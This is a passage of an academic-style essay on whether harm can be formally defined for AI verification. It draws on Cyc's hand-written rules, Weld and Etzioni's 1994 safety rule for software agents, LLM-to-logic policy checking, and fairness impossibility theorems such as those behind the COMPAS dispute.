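Johnston and Williams (2007), in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, modelled an eggshell as 60 points joined by 90 springs, applied simple laws of motion, and showed the shell cracking when it fell onto a table. They argue that logic gives engineers little guidance on which of two representations is better, and that different engineers simplify in different ways, so their theories are hard to combine. They had no standard measure for comparing their method with the logical ones,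 but the simulation made "cracked" easier to define. A shell is cracked when some of its springs have snapped, and the laws of motion determine when that happens. Harm has no comparable underlying theory. The causal definitions of harm come closest, but somebody has to supply a welfare function.

### Repairing a definition of "fragile"

The word "fragile" is a good test case because people apply it with little hesitation. A first attempt to define it in logic might be

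$$\mathrm{Fragile}(x)\iff\forall t:\ \mathrm{Dropped}(x,t)\Rightarrow\mathrm{Breaks}(x,t).$$

An object is fragile if it breaks whenever somebody drops it. In logic, an "if" statement is true when its condition is never met, so an anvil that nobody has ever dropped counts as fragile. Repairing the rule leads to further exceptions:

| An object is fragile if | Exception | What the repair has to take into account |
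|---|---|---|
| It breaks whenever somebody drops it | An anvil that nobody has dropped | What would happen in a fall |
| It would break if somebody dropped it | A wine glass in a padded box | Packaging |
| It would break if somebody unpacked and dropped it | A cobweb, which lands intact but tears at a touch | How much force most objects withstand |
| It would break under a force that most objects of its size withstand | A lump of peanut butter, which comes apart easily | Which things a division destroys |

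Lenat (1995) includes the last distinction in his sample statements from Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

Each repair improves the definition, and a parcel company could probably use the last version. But the repairs also introduce "packaging", "most" and "break", which need their own definitions. Someone who hopes to define harm can point out that the exceptions are getting rarer. A sceptic can answer that nobody knows how many are left, and that an attacker would look for them.

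### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought the answer was to write down enough knowledge. He started Cyc in 1984 and directed it until his death in 2023. Its staff wrote rules stating what authors normally assume their readers know. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that the staff found many of these rules by studying ordinary sentences. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. To work this out, a program needs to know that horses have heads and barns have roofs.

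The staff then generalised each fact as far as they could while keeping it true by default, for example to "animals have heads". Such rules have systematic exceptions, individual exceptions and exceptions to the exceptions. When a new rule contradicted an old one, the staff usually limited each to the contexts where it held, such as a period of years.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. By 2023 the team had spent 2,000 person-years, matching his higher estimate, but had written tens of millions of rules and other assertions, about 50 to 100 times as many as he had estimated. There was still no agreed point at which Cyc would be complete.

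Cyc's logical language can express complicated thoughts, such as one country's hopes about another country's beliefs, but general proof search in such a language is extremely slow. Lenat reports that over a million queries in a row timed out when they reached Cyc's general theorem prover, so the team switched it off. Cyc instead uses more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem. Anyone who hopes to prove that a system is harmless could face the same trade-off, because a verifier may not be able to find proofs quickly enough in a language that can express harm.

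Cyc's conclusions can also be false even when the logic is sound, because some of its rules are only usually true. In one example, Lenat and Marcus derive that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, using six rules that include "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". If each rule held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about 74%. Under the same assumption, the figure for an argument with 100 steps that each hold in 99% of cases is about 37%.

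People who have assessed Cyc disagree about its value:

- Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the cost at $200 million and concludes that the project failed, with no evidence of general intelligence. Liu also blames its secrecy.
- Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it "a magnificent experiment" that showed the need to go beyond logic, though he never managed to use it himself.
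- Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, and thinks that somebody still has to do what he attempted.

Cyc found commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. An investigator can use that as a lead and check it, but a verifier would treat the rule behind it as true without exception. Cyc never competed on public benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell how often its rules gave the right answer.

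Lenat and Marcus didn't expect to write a complete definition of harm. They wanted an AI system to follow principles such as not causing physical or emotional harm, but noted that a doctor causes pain by putting a dislocated shoulder back into place. They proposed general principles, with revisions for particular contexts, that everyone affected could inspect. They also thought people would never all agree on the principles.

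### Why the definitions kept failing

Hand-written definitions had trouble with exceptions, which suggests that developers who publish a definition of harm will have to keep repairing it, as happened with the causal definitions. Default rules make exceptions easier to add, but a proof requires a rule that already includes them.

Concepts may also be hard to define because they depend on each other. Hayes's handle problem, in Miller and Morgenstern's collection, is to write a rule that determines from an object's shape whether part of it can be a handle. An inverted cone or a rope tied to a door can be a handle, but a blunt cone can't. Such a rule has to include facts about hands, grip and weight. If harm is similar, defining it requires formalising much of what people know about bodies, minds and social life.

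There is also no test for when a theory is finished. Checking that every rule in a theory of harm is correct doesn't reveal which rules are missing. *Radically Incomplete Reasoning about Containers*, which sets out rules for reasoning about boxes, cups and the like, explicitly doesn't claim to be a complete theory of containers.

Lenat also worried about brittleness, the tendency of a program to fail badly just outside the subject it was built for. His example was a program for diagnosing skin diseases that diagnoses measles when asked about a rusty old car. The program has no rule that excludes cars, because its designers never expected anyone to ask about one. A formal rule for dangerous chemicals might similarly classify a fraudulent investment scheme as harmless because it involves no chemicals.

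The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a more radical explanation in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that everyday understanding is mostly not a set of facts and rules, and that people see what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and habits. He later pointed out that chairs would not be for sitting on if human knees bent backwards like a flamingo's. He also thought that rules lead to a regress, because a program that needs a rule to decide which rules are relevant would need another rule to apply the first.

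McCarthy replied to such doubts that the critics' examples were persuasive mainly because they considered too few concepts. He thought that anyone who could state a commonsense problem well had already made much of the progress towards formalising it. This may be true of individual problems, but the egg example shows how much work can remain after someone states a problem clearly.

Davis's survey suggests a better reply to Dreyfus, which is that researchers can use logic to describe what a reasoner knows without claiming that the reasoner stores it as logic. A program that solves differential equations numerically contains none of the axioms of the real numbers, but those axioms explain why it works. So even if Dreyfus was right about how people think, a formula for harm could still exist. But people may be unable to find one by examining their own thoughts, which was how Cyc's staff found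 much of their material. Neural networks later learned to recognise chairs and stop signs from examples, which supports Dreyfus's view that a list of rules is a poor way to capture such skills.

Drew McDermott had worked on logical theories of common sense before he turned against the approach in 1987. He argued that Hayes's plan to write down knowledge before writing programs that use it made sense only if a large part of thinking were deduction, which he no longer believed. A doctor who guesses a disease from symptoms, for example, isn't deducing it. Without a working program, researchers also had little way to tell whether their axioms were any good.

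Defenders replied that a logical theory is like the official description of a programming language, which determines what a compiler should produce without being a compiler. Others chose a small domain, collected inferences that everybody would accept, and checked that their theory justified them. This gives researchers a test, but the test is a list of examples that people have judged, much like a labelled set. McDermott's point about deduction matters less for verification, because a verifier only does deduction. His complaint that nothing checks the axioms matters more, because a proof can be valid even if it relies on a bad definition.

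### A formal rule against harm in 1994

In *The First Law of Robotics*, the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to write a rule against harm for software agents. They began with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They imagined an agent that is told to free up disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents.

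Instead of defining harm, they defined what it means for an agent to disturb something. A user writes a condition C that the agent must leave alone. Let W₀ be the state of the world before the agent starts, W_j its state after the agent's j-th action, and θ a choice of particular objects for C to refer to. A plan is safe if

$$W_0\models C\theta\ \Rightarrow\ W_j\models C\theta\qquad\text{for all } j\text{ and }\theta,$$

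where ⊨ means "makes true". In words, if the condition holds for some object at the start, no action may make it false. For the disk, C is "f is on the backup tape, or f exists as a file". Deleting a document that isn't on the tape would make this false.

The agent checks each action before adding it to its plan. If an action would violate a condition, the agent can look for a way to avoid the violation, for instance by copying the document to tape first. If there is none, it refuses the action, even if a person ordered it. A weaker rule, "restore", requires the agent to tidy up after itself, for example by compressing files again after reading them, but a direct order can override this rule.

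The starting state works as a baseline, so an agent doesn't have to repair what was already wrong. Two conditions can never contradict each other, because doing nothing satisfies both. The check is also fast. But it assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has a predictable result. Weld and Etzioni listed weakening these assumptions as an open problem, and did not claim to have found the right way to represent harm.

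The example also has a loophole, because an agent could free up space by emptying a document instead of deleting it. The file would still exist, so condition C would still hold, but the text would be gone. The user could add the file's contents to the condition, but then the agent couldn't make an ordinary edit to a document that isn't on tape. The formula for "disturb" works in both cases, and the difficulty is writing a C that captures what the user cares about.

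Weld and Etzioni found the second half of Asimov's law harder. An agent that had to prevent all harm might look for dangers instead of doing its job, and users would probably find its interventions extremely annoying. They also thought that wasting resources was a form of harm, but making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, so the rule would have to specify how many are acceptable.

### Language models as authors of rules

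Lenat's team spent roughly ten minutes on each assertion in Cyc. A language model can write one in seconds, and it has already learned much of the background knowledge that the team had to write down. Several groups now use language models to turn written policies into logic, so that a solver can check whether an answer or action complies.

Amazon Web Services has offered such a check since August 2025. A language model converts a customer's policy document into logical rules over named variables, and the customer reviews and tests them. When a chatbot answers a question, a model translates the answer into the same variables, and a solver determines whether it is consistent with the rules. Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%, but that is the seller's own best case, and a customer with a different policy can't infer from it how often the rules will match the policy's intended meaning.

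Academic results on a simpler translation task are more mixed. In tests by Elboher and colleagues, language models sometimes misread plain-English requirements and translated them without a condition the user had stated.

Some translation errors are easy to find. Suppose a hospital's policy is: "Staff may share a record if the patient agrees or the case is urgent and a doctor approves." There are two ways to read it:

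$$A=\mathrm{agrees}\vee(\mathrm{urgent}\wedge\mathrm{approved}),\qquad B=(\mathrm{agrees}\vee\mathrm{urgent})\wedge\mathrm{approved}.$$

If two models translate the sentence differently, a solver can find the cases where the translations give different results. Here they differ in two of the eight possible combinations, and in both the patient agrees but the doctor hasn't approved. Someone at the hospital can then say whether staff may share the record in that situation. This is much better than asking an administrator to proofread logic, and Cyc's staff would have found it useful.

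But if both models choose the same wrong reading, the solver will find no difference, and language models often share errors. Small error rates also add up. If a policy has 200 rules and a model has an independent 99% chance of translating each one correctly, the chance that all 200 are correct is only 13%.

A solver also can't check what "urgent" means. A policy about harm would have variables such as "the answer encourages self-harm", and a language model would have to decide whether each is true of a given answer. The solver then combines these judgements without error, but they come from the same kind of model that an ordinary guardrail uses. The approach works best when a policy has many interacting conditions that are each easy to check, as with refund deadlines or access rights. It helps less with harm, because the conditions are hard to check.

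Language models have removed most of the labour that made Cyc so expensive, and solvers help with contradictions and ambiguous grammar. Models can also quickly suggest exceptions, such as the cobweb or the paper bowl. But these tools don't show that a set of rules is complete or matches what its authors meant. Someone could ask the model that wrote the rules, but its answer would reflect any misunderstanding in them.

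Cyc's published totals count assertions, not errors, so they can't show whether its exceptions were running out. An experiment could test whether exceptions run out for a narrow kind of harm, such as dangerous advice about medicines. A team would use language models to write formal rules and then freeze them. People who had not seen the rules, some of them paid to find exceptions, would write 3,000 new cases, and a panel would discard those it couldn't agree on. The team would count the rules' errors, repair the rules and repeat the test with a new batch. If the error rate fell from 5% to 1% to 0.1% over successive batches while the rules stayed short enough to read, that would be strong evidence that a usable formal definition is possible for at least one kind of harm. If the error rate stayed at 1% while the number of rules kept growing, the sceptics would be right that writing rules faster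 doesn't solve the problem.

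## What the conflict among fairness definitions implies for harm

Lenat's team could never finish its definitions because new exceptions kept turning up. By contrast, researchers have written dozens of formal definitions of a fair prediction. Most fit on one line, and a computer can check each against a table of results. But several of the most convincing ones conflict, so in most real situations no program or person can satisfy them all. If harm is like fairness, a developer who finds a good formula for harm may also find other good formulas that contradict it.

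### Three criteria for a fair prediction

Suppose a program labels each defendant as high-risk or low-risk. Let Y be 1 if the defendant reoffends and 0 if not, let D be 1 if the program labels him high-risk, and let G be his group. Each criterion requires a certain probability to be the same in both groups.

| Criterion | What must be equal | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Equal predictive value | The share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend | $P(Y=1\mid D=1,G)$ |
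| Equal false positive rates | The share of people who don't reoffend but get a high-risk label | $P(D=1\mid Y=0,G)$ |
| Equal false negative rates | The share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label | $P(D=0\mid Y=1,G)$ |

Many programs produce a score S between 0 and 1 instead of a label. The counterpart of equal predictive value is then calibration, which requires that a share s of the people with score s reoffend, in each group:

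$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=g)=s .$$

All three criteria have obvious appeal. A judge wants a high-risk label to mean the same thing for every defendant, and a defendant who will not reoffend wants the same protection from a wrong label as defendants from other groups who will not reoffend either.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 these criteria came into conflict over COMPAS, a risk score that courts across the United States use. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police had arrested them for a new offence within two years. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

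| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disagreed about whether the tool was biased, and each was right by its own criterion. ProPublica concluded that it was biased because black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that the tool's predictive value was about the same for both groups. Other researchers found that it was also well calibrated.

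Researchers had a similar argument about educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that those researchers also proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. The COMPAS dispute led to new proofs within a year.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap in error rates follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be a group's prevalence, the share of its members who reoffend. Let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the predictive value. The program correctly labels a share p(1 − FNR) of the group high-risk and wrongly labels a share (1 − p)FPR high-risk. Since PPV is the correct share of all high-risk labels, the ratio of wrong labels to correct ones is

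$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}=\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}},$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different prevalences, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 members, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

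| | Prevalence 0.5 | Prevalence 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correct high-risk labels (80% of them) | 400 | 200 |
| All high-risk labels, if 80% are correct | 500 | 250 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 100 | 50 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| **False positive rate** | **20%** | **6.7%** |

A designer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 20% by wrongly labelling 150 of its members, instead of 50, as high-risk. But then only 200 of its 350 high-risk labels, or 57%, would be correct, compared with 80% in the first group.

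The same calculation shows that most of the COMPAS gap would have remained even if both groups had had the predictive value and false negative rate that ProPublica found for all defendants together (61% and 37%). The false positive rates would still have been 42% for black defendants and 26% for white ones.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Its three conditions are calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for everyone else in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal prevalence or the program predicts perfectly.

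A short argument shows why. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its prevalence p. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who don't, the same in both groups. Then

$$p=p\,x+(1-p)\,y,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\,(1-x)=(1-p)\,y .$$

With a prevalence of 0.5, this means 1 − x = y. With a prevalence of 0.25, it means 1 − x = 3y. Both equations hold only if y = 0 and x = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the prevalences are equal, there is only one equation, and giving everyone the same score satisfies it. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a program's.

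### Whether a compromise is good enough

One reply to the theorems is that exact equality is unnecessary. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They found many models that met all three criteria within a small margin, both in calculations and in experiments on five real datasets, even when prevalence differed moderately between groups.

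For example, suppose the prevalences are 20% and 30%. With a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, the false positive rates are 10% and 17%, a gap of 7 points. A designer can spread that gap across the criteria. If the first group has a predictive value of 57.5% and a false negative rate of 37.5%, and the second has 62.5% and 42.5%, the false positive rates are 11.5% and 14.8%, and no gap is larger than 5 points. The same adjustment to the groups with prevalences of 25% and 50% still leaves a gap of more than 8 points, so compromise gets harder as the prevalences move apart.

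Bell and colleagues also found that more models qualify when a program can select only a few people, such as when there are only a handful of job interviews to give. This finding is only mildly reassuring, because a program that selects very few people has a very low false positive rate and a very high false negative rate in every group, so neither rate can differ much between groups.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that people can build responsible systems even though fairness definitions conflict, and cites experiments on 18 datasets in which the trade-offs were smaller than the theorems suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if prevalences are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. The two results are compatible because "nearly" can cover a gap of several points. Whether a 5-point gap is acceptable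 is a moral judgement, and someone in the group with the higher false positive rate may judge it differently from the designer.

Matsui Smola and Smola derive a limit on another compromise, between equal error rates and equal selection rates for both groups. The gap in selection rates plus the larger gap in error rates must be at least the difference in prevalence times the program's usefulness, measured as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. With prevalences of 50% and 25% and a usefulness of 0.6, the sum must be at least 15 percentage points. A program can reduce it further only by becoming less useful.

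Other researchers change the assumptions. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, replace calibration with a weaker condition, which they call Spanning, and show that it is compatible with equal error rates in nontrivial cases. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that prevalence is fixed. If people respond to how a system classifies them, a designer can choose rules and rewards that make both groups comply at the same rate, which allows equal error rates and equal predictive value to hold together. But if complying is systematically more burdensome for one group, this works only if the stakes differ between the groups, which violates another criterion, equal stakes.

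All these calculations also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. COMPAS's critics and defenders both counted arrests, but some people commit crimes without being arrested. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a study in which researchers resampled hiring data to equalise prevalence. Traditional measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

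### Whether all the criteria express fairness

Another reply is that the criteria measure different things, so nobody should expect one system to satisfy them all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score used for two groups with prevalences of 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 0.50 for both groups, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and brings its false negative rate close to the first group's. But a person with a score of 0.4 is now labeled high-risk only in the second group, and the high-risk label is correct about 54% of the time in that group, compared with 73% in the first.

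Which fairness criterion matters most depends on the decision. For a screening test that only leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. When a court detains people, false positives matter more, because each one is a person detained who would not have offended. A doctor who reads a risk score and sets one threshold needs the score to be calibrated. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) works out when each criterion amounts to giving both groups the same benefit.

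*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that fairness definitions still conflict when they all measure people's benefit, if they scale that benefit differently. Suppose a programme raises one group's welfare from 40 to 60 and another's from 10 to 60, and the most either could reach is 80. Both groups end up at 75% of the maximum, so they seem equally well served, but the first group got half of its possible gain and the second got 71%.

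In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden examines eleven criteria and argues that none except perhaps calibration is necessary for fairness, because a perfectly fair algorithm can violate all the others, even when prevalence is equal across groups.

In a simple example, everyone in two rooms holds a coin, and a program that knows each coin's bias predicts heads if heads is more likely than tails. In the first room, half of the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. In the second, the figures are 60% and 40%. Half of the tosses in each room come up heads, so the prevalences are equal, but the false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. The second rate is higher because those coins are harder to predict, not because anyone has treated the second room unfairly. The program could equalise the rates only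 by deliberately making worse predictions.

This argument is convincing for coins, but *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden, by Hertweck and three colleagues, that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. The coins also have known biases, whereas a court doesn't know a defendant's true chance of reoffending. If a program predicts one group badly because its developers collected less data about that group, its higher error rate reflects how they built it and not only facts about the world.

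Calibration has critics too. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary decisions, such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Calibration for a few groups also doesn't guarantee calibration for smaller ones, so a score can be calibrated for men, women, the young and the old but misleading for young women. Even those who hold that only one criterion counts therefore don't agree on which one.

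### Language models

The fairness criteria need a decision, an outcome and a population. A court's risk score has all three, but a chatbot that drafts emails, explains recipes and debugs code usually has none, so a drafted email can't be classed as a false positive.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a general-purpose language model can't be fair under any existing technical framework. One of its arguments is that fairness requirements differ between uses. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, but the same model may need to consider it when advising a patient or drafting an email about a conflict between colleagues. Another is that developers can combine two fair models into an unfair system.

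Developers therefore use simpler measures. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) distinguishes metrics that compare a model's outputs for different groups from metrics that compare the probabilities it gives to possible outputs. Anthis and colleagues think that such tests are useful but that passing them doesn't make a model fair. They recommend evaluating models in specific contexts, together with the people affected, and using AI to extend these evaluations to more contexts.

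Their claim of impossibility is weaker than Chouldechova's or Kleinberg and colleagues'. They acknowledge that they did not develop it mathematically and that a new framework might avoid the problems. The old criteria still apply when a company gives a language model a fixed task, such as selecting job applicants. The paper does show that a definition can be exact and still be useless for a system that does many different things.

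### Guardrails and the same arithmetic

The fairness theorems apply directly to harm in one case, that of a guardrail classifier used on platforms with different shares of harmful messages. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones on every platform. Where 10% of messages are harmful, 83% of the messages it blocks are harmful. Where 0.1% of messages are harmful, 4% of the messages it blocks are harmful. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect classifier can't have the same error rates on both platforms and also be right equally often when it blocks a message.

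Even if everyone agreed on which messages are harmful, a regulator generally could not get both equal error rates and equal predictive value across groups. This conflict is about predicting harm, but defining harm could raise a similar one if people want several things from a definition that no single formula can provide.

### Conflicts between conditions on harm

The two drugs with equal survival rates show a small conflict between two requirements for a definition of harm. If the definition depends only on outcome rates, it cannot count the drug that kills patients who would have lived without it as the more harmful one.

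The dispute between Richens and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues contains another. Many people would accept each of these conditions on its own:

- If a patient dies and nothing the doctor could have done would have saved him, the doctor's choice of treatment didn't harm him.
- If a patient dies and another available treatment would have saved him, the choice did harm him.
- The harm that a treatment does to a patient doesn't depend on which other treatments the hospital has in stock.

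Suppose a hospital has only drug A, and a patient who takes it dies, but would also have died untreated. By the first condition, giving him drug A didn't harm him. If the hospital had also stocked drug B, which would have saved him, then by the second condition giving him drug A did harm him, but the third condition requires the answer to stay the same. Richens and colleagues avoid the contradiction by giving up the second condition when their baseline is no treatment, and Beckers and colleagues by giving up the third. The example of Batman's heart attack is a reason to doubt the first. Dropping any of the three conditions produces a formula that some people will reject.

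Published theorems about welfare come close to this. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes a result by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that no ranking of possible populations meets five conditions that each seem reasonable. Together, the conditions require a circle of situations, each better than the next. The result matters for harm when a decision affects who will exist, as a large-scale climate or population policy might, but much less for a chatbot's advice on medicines.

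The same survey covers Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings, which is relevant when developers base a definition of harm on many people's verdicts. Suppose three raters rank three answers from most to least harmful. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three think A is more harmful than B, two think B is more harmful than C, and two think C is more harmful than A, so a majority vote can't identify the most harmful answer. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. Labeling each answer harmful or not harmful avoids this circular result, but developers can't use those labels to decide which of two harmful answers to prevent first.

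### Where the comparison with fairness breaks down

Formulas exposed disagreements about fairness that the ordinary word had hidden. ProPublica and Northpointe could have argued for years about whether COMPAS was "biased". The identity showed that they wanted different things, and that a better program could reduce the conflict but not end it unless it predicted perfectly. Stating a baseline similarly exposes disagreements about harm.

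The fairness criteria use the same four counts, the right and wrong labels for people who reoffend and for people who don't, so one line of algebra connects them. The definitions of harm share no such set of counts, and changing any of their inputs can make a conflict between them appear or disappear. Anyone with a program's results can check whether its false positive rates are equal, but checking a counterfactual definition of harm requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

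The fairness criteria also avoid the hardest part of defining harm. They require a record of who reoffended, and no comparable record exists for harm. Fairness researchers found exact definitions partly because they could leave it to the police and the courts to record the outcome. Chouldechova herself calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a developer can't certify fairness, in their sense, by requiring as many compatible criteria as possible. If the data of two groups differ at all, any finite list of criteria that the groups satisfy leaves out another that they violate. Lists of hazards have a similar problem, since a system can pass every category and still cause a harm that nobody listed. But their notion of a criterion is so broad that two groups violate one whenever the average of any measurable feature differs between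 them. A difference in average height would be enough, and hardly anyone would call that unfair. On the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the best two criteria was too small to measure. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that every list of harms must leave out something important.

Formal definitions can still be useful even though fairness criteria conflict. A verifier can check that a program's false positive rates for two groups differ by less than 5 percentage points on a given dataset. This result is informative if it is reported as that, not as proof that the program is fair. A proof about harm would likewise need to be reported as a proof of the specific property checked.

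### A test for harm

The three conditions on harm above show that conflicts exist, but showing that they matter as much as the conflicts among fairness definitions would require a theorem and two measurements.

An impossibility theorem for harm would list conditions on a definition, prove that no definition meets them all, and state the exceptions, as Kleinberg and colleagues did for fairness, where the exceptions are equal prevalence and perfect prediction. Researchers would then have to find out whether people accept the conditions. They could ask one group about each condition in general terms, and another about concrete cases in which the conditions clash. If most people dropped the same condition once they saw a clash, the conflict would have a solution, much as Hedden thinks calibration solves the conflict over fairness.

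Researchers could also measure how often the conflict affects real decisions. They could simulate thousands of patients for whom the model specifies the outcome of every treatment, apply the definitions of Richens and colleagues and of Beckers and colleagues to the same decisions, and count how often they favour different treatments. If the definitions disagreed in 1% of cases, a hospital could use either one and refer the exceptions to a committee, and the disagreement would be equivalent to Bell and colleagues' small margins. If they disagreed in a third of cases, and people still insisted on all the conditions, harm would be in the same position as fairness, and a hospital would have to choose a definition before anyone could prove that its treatments met it.
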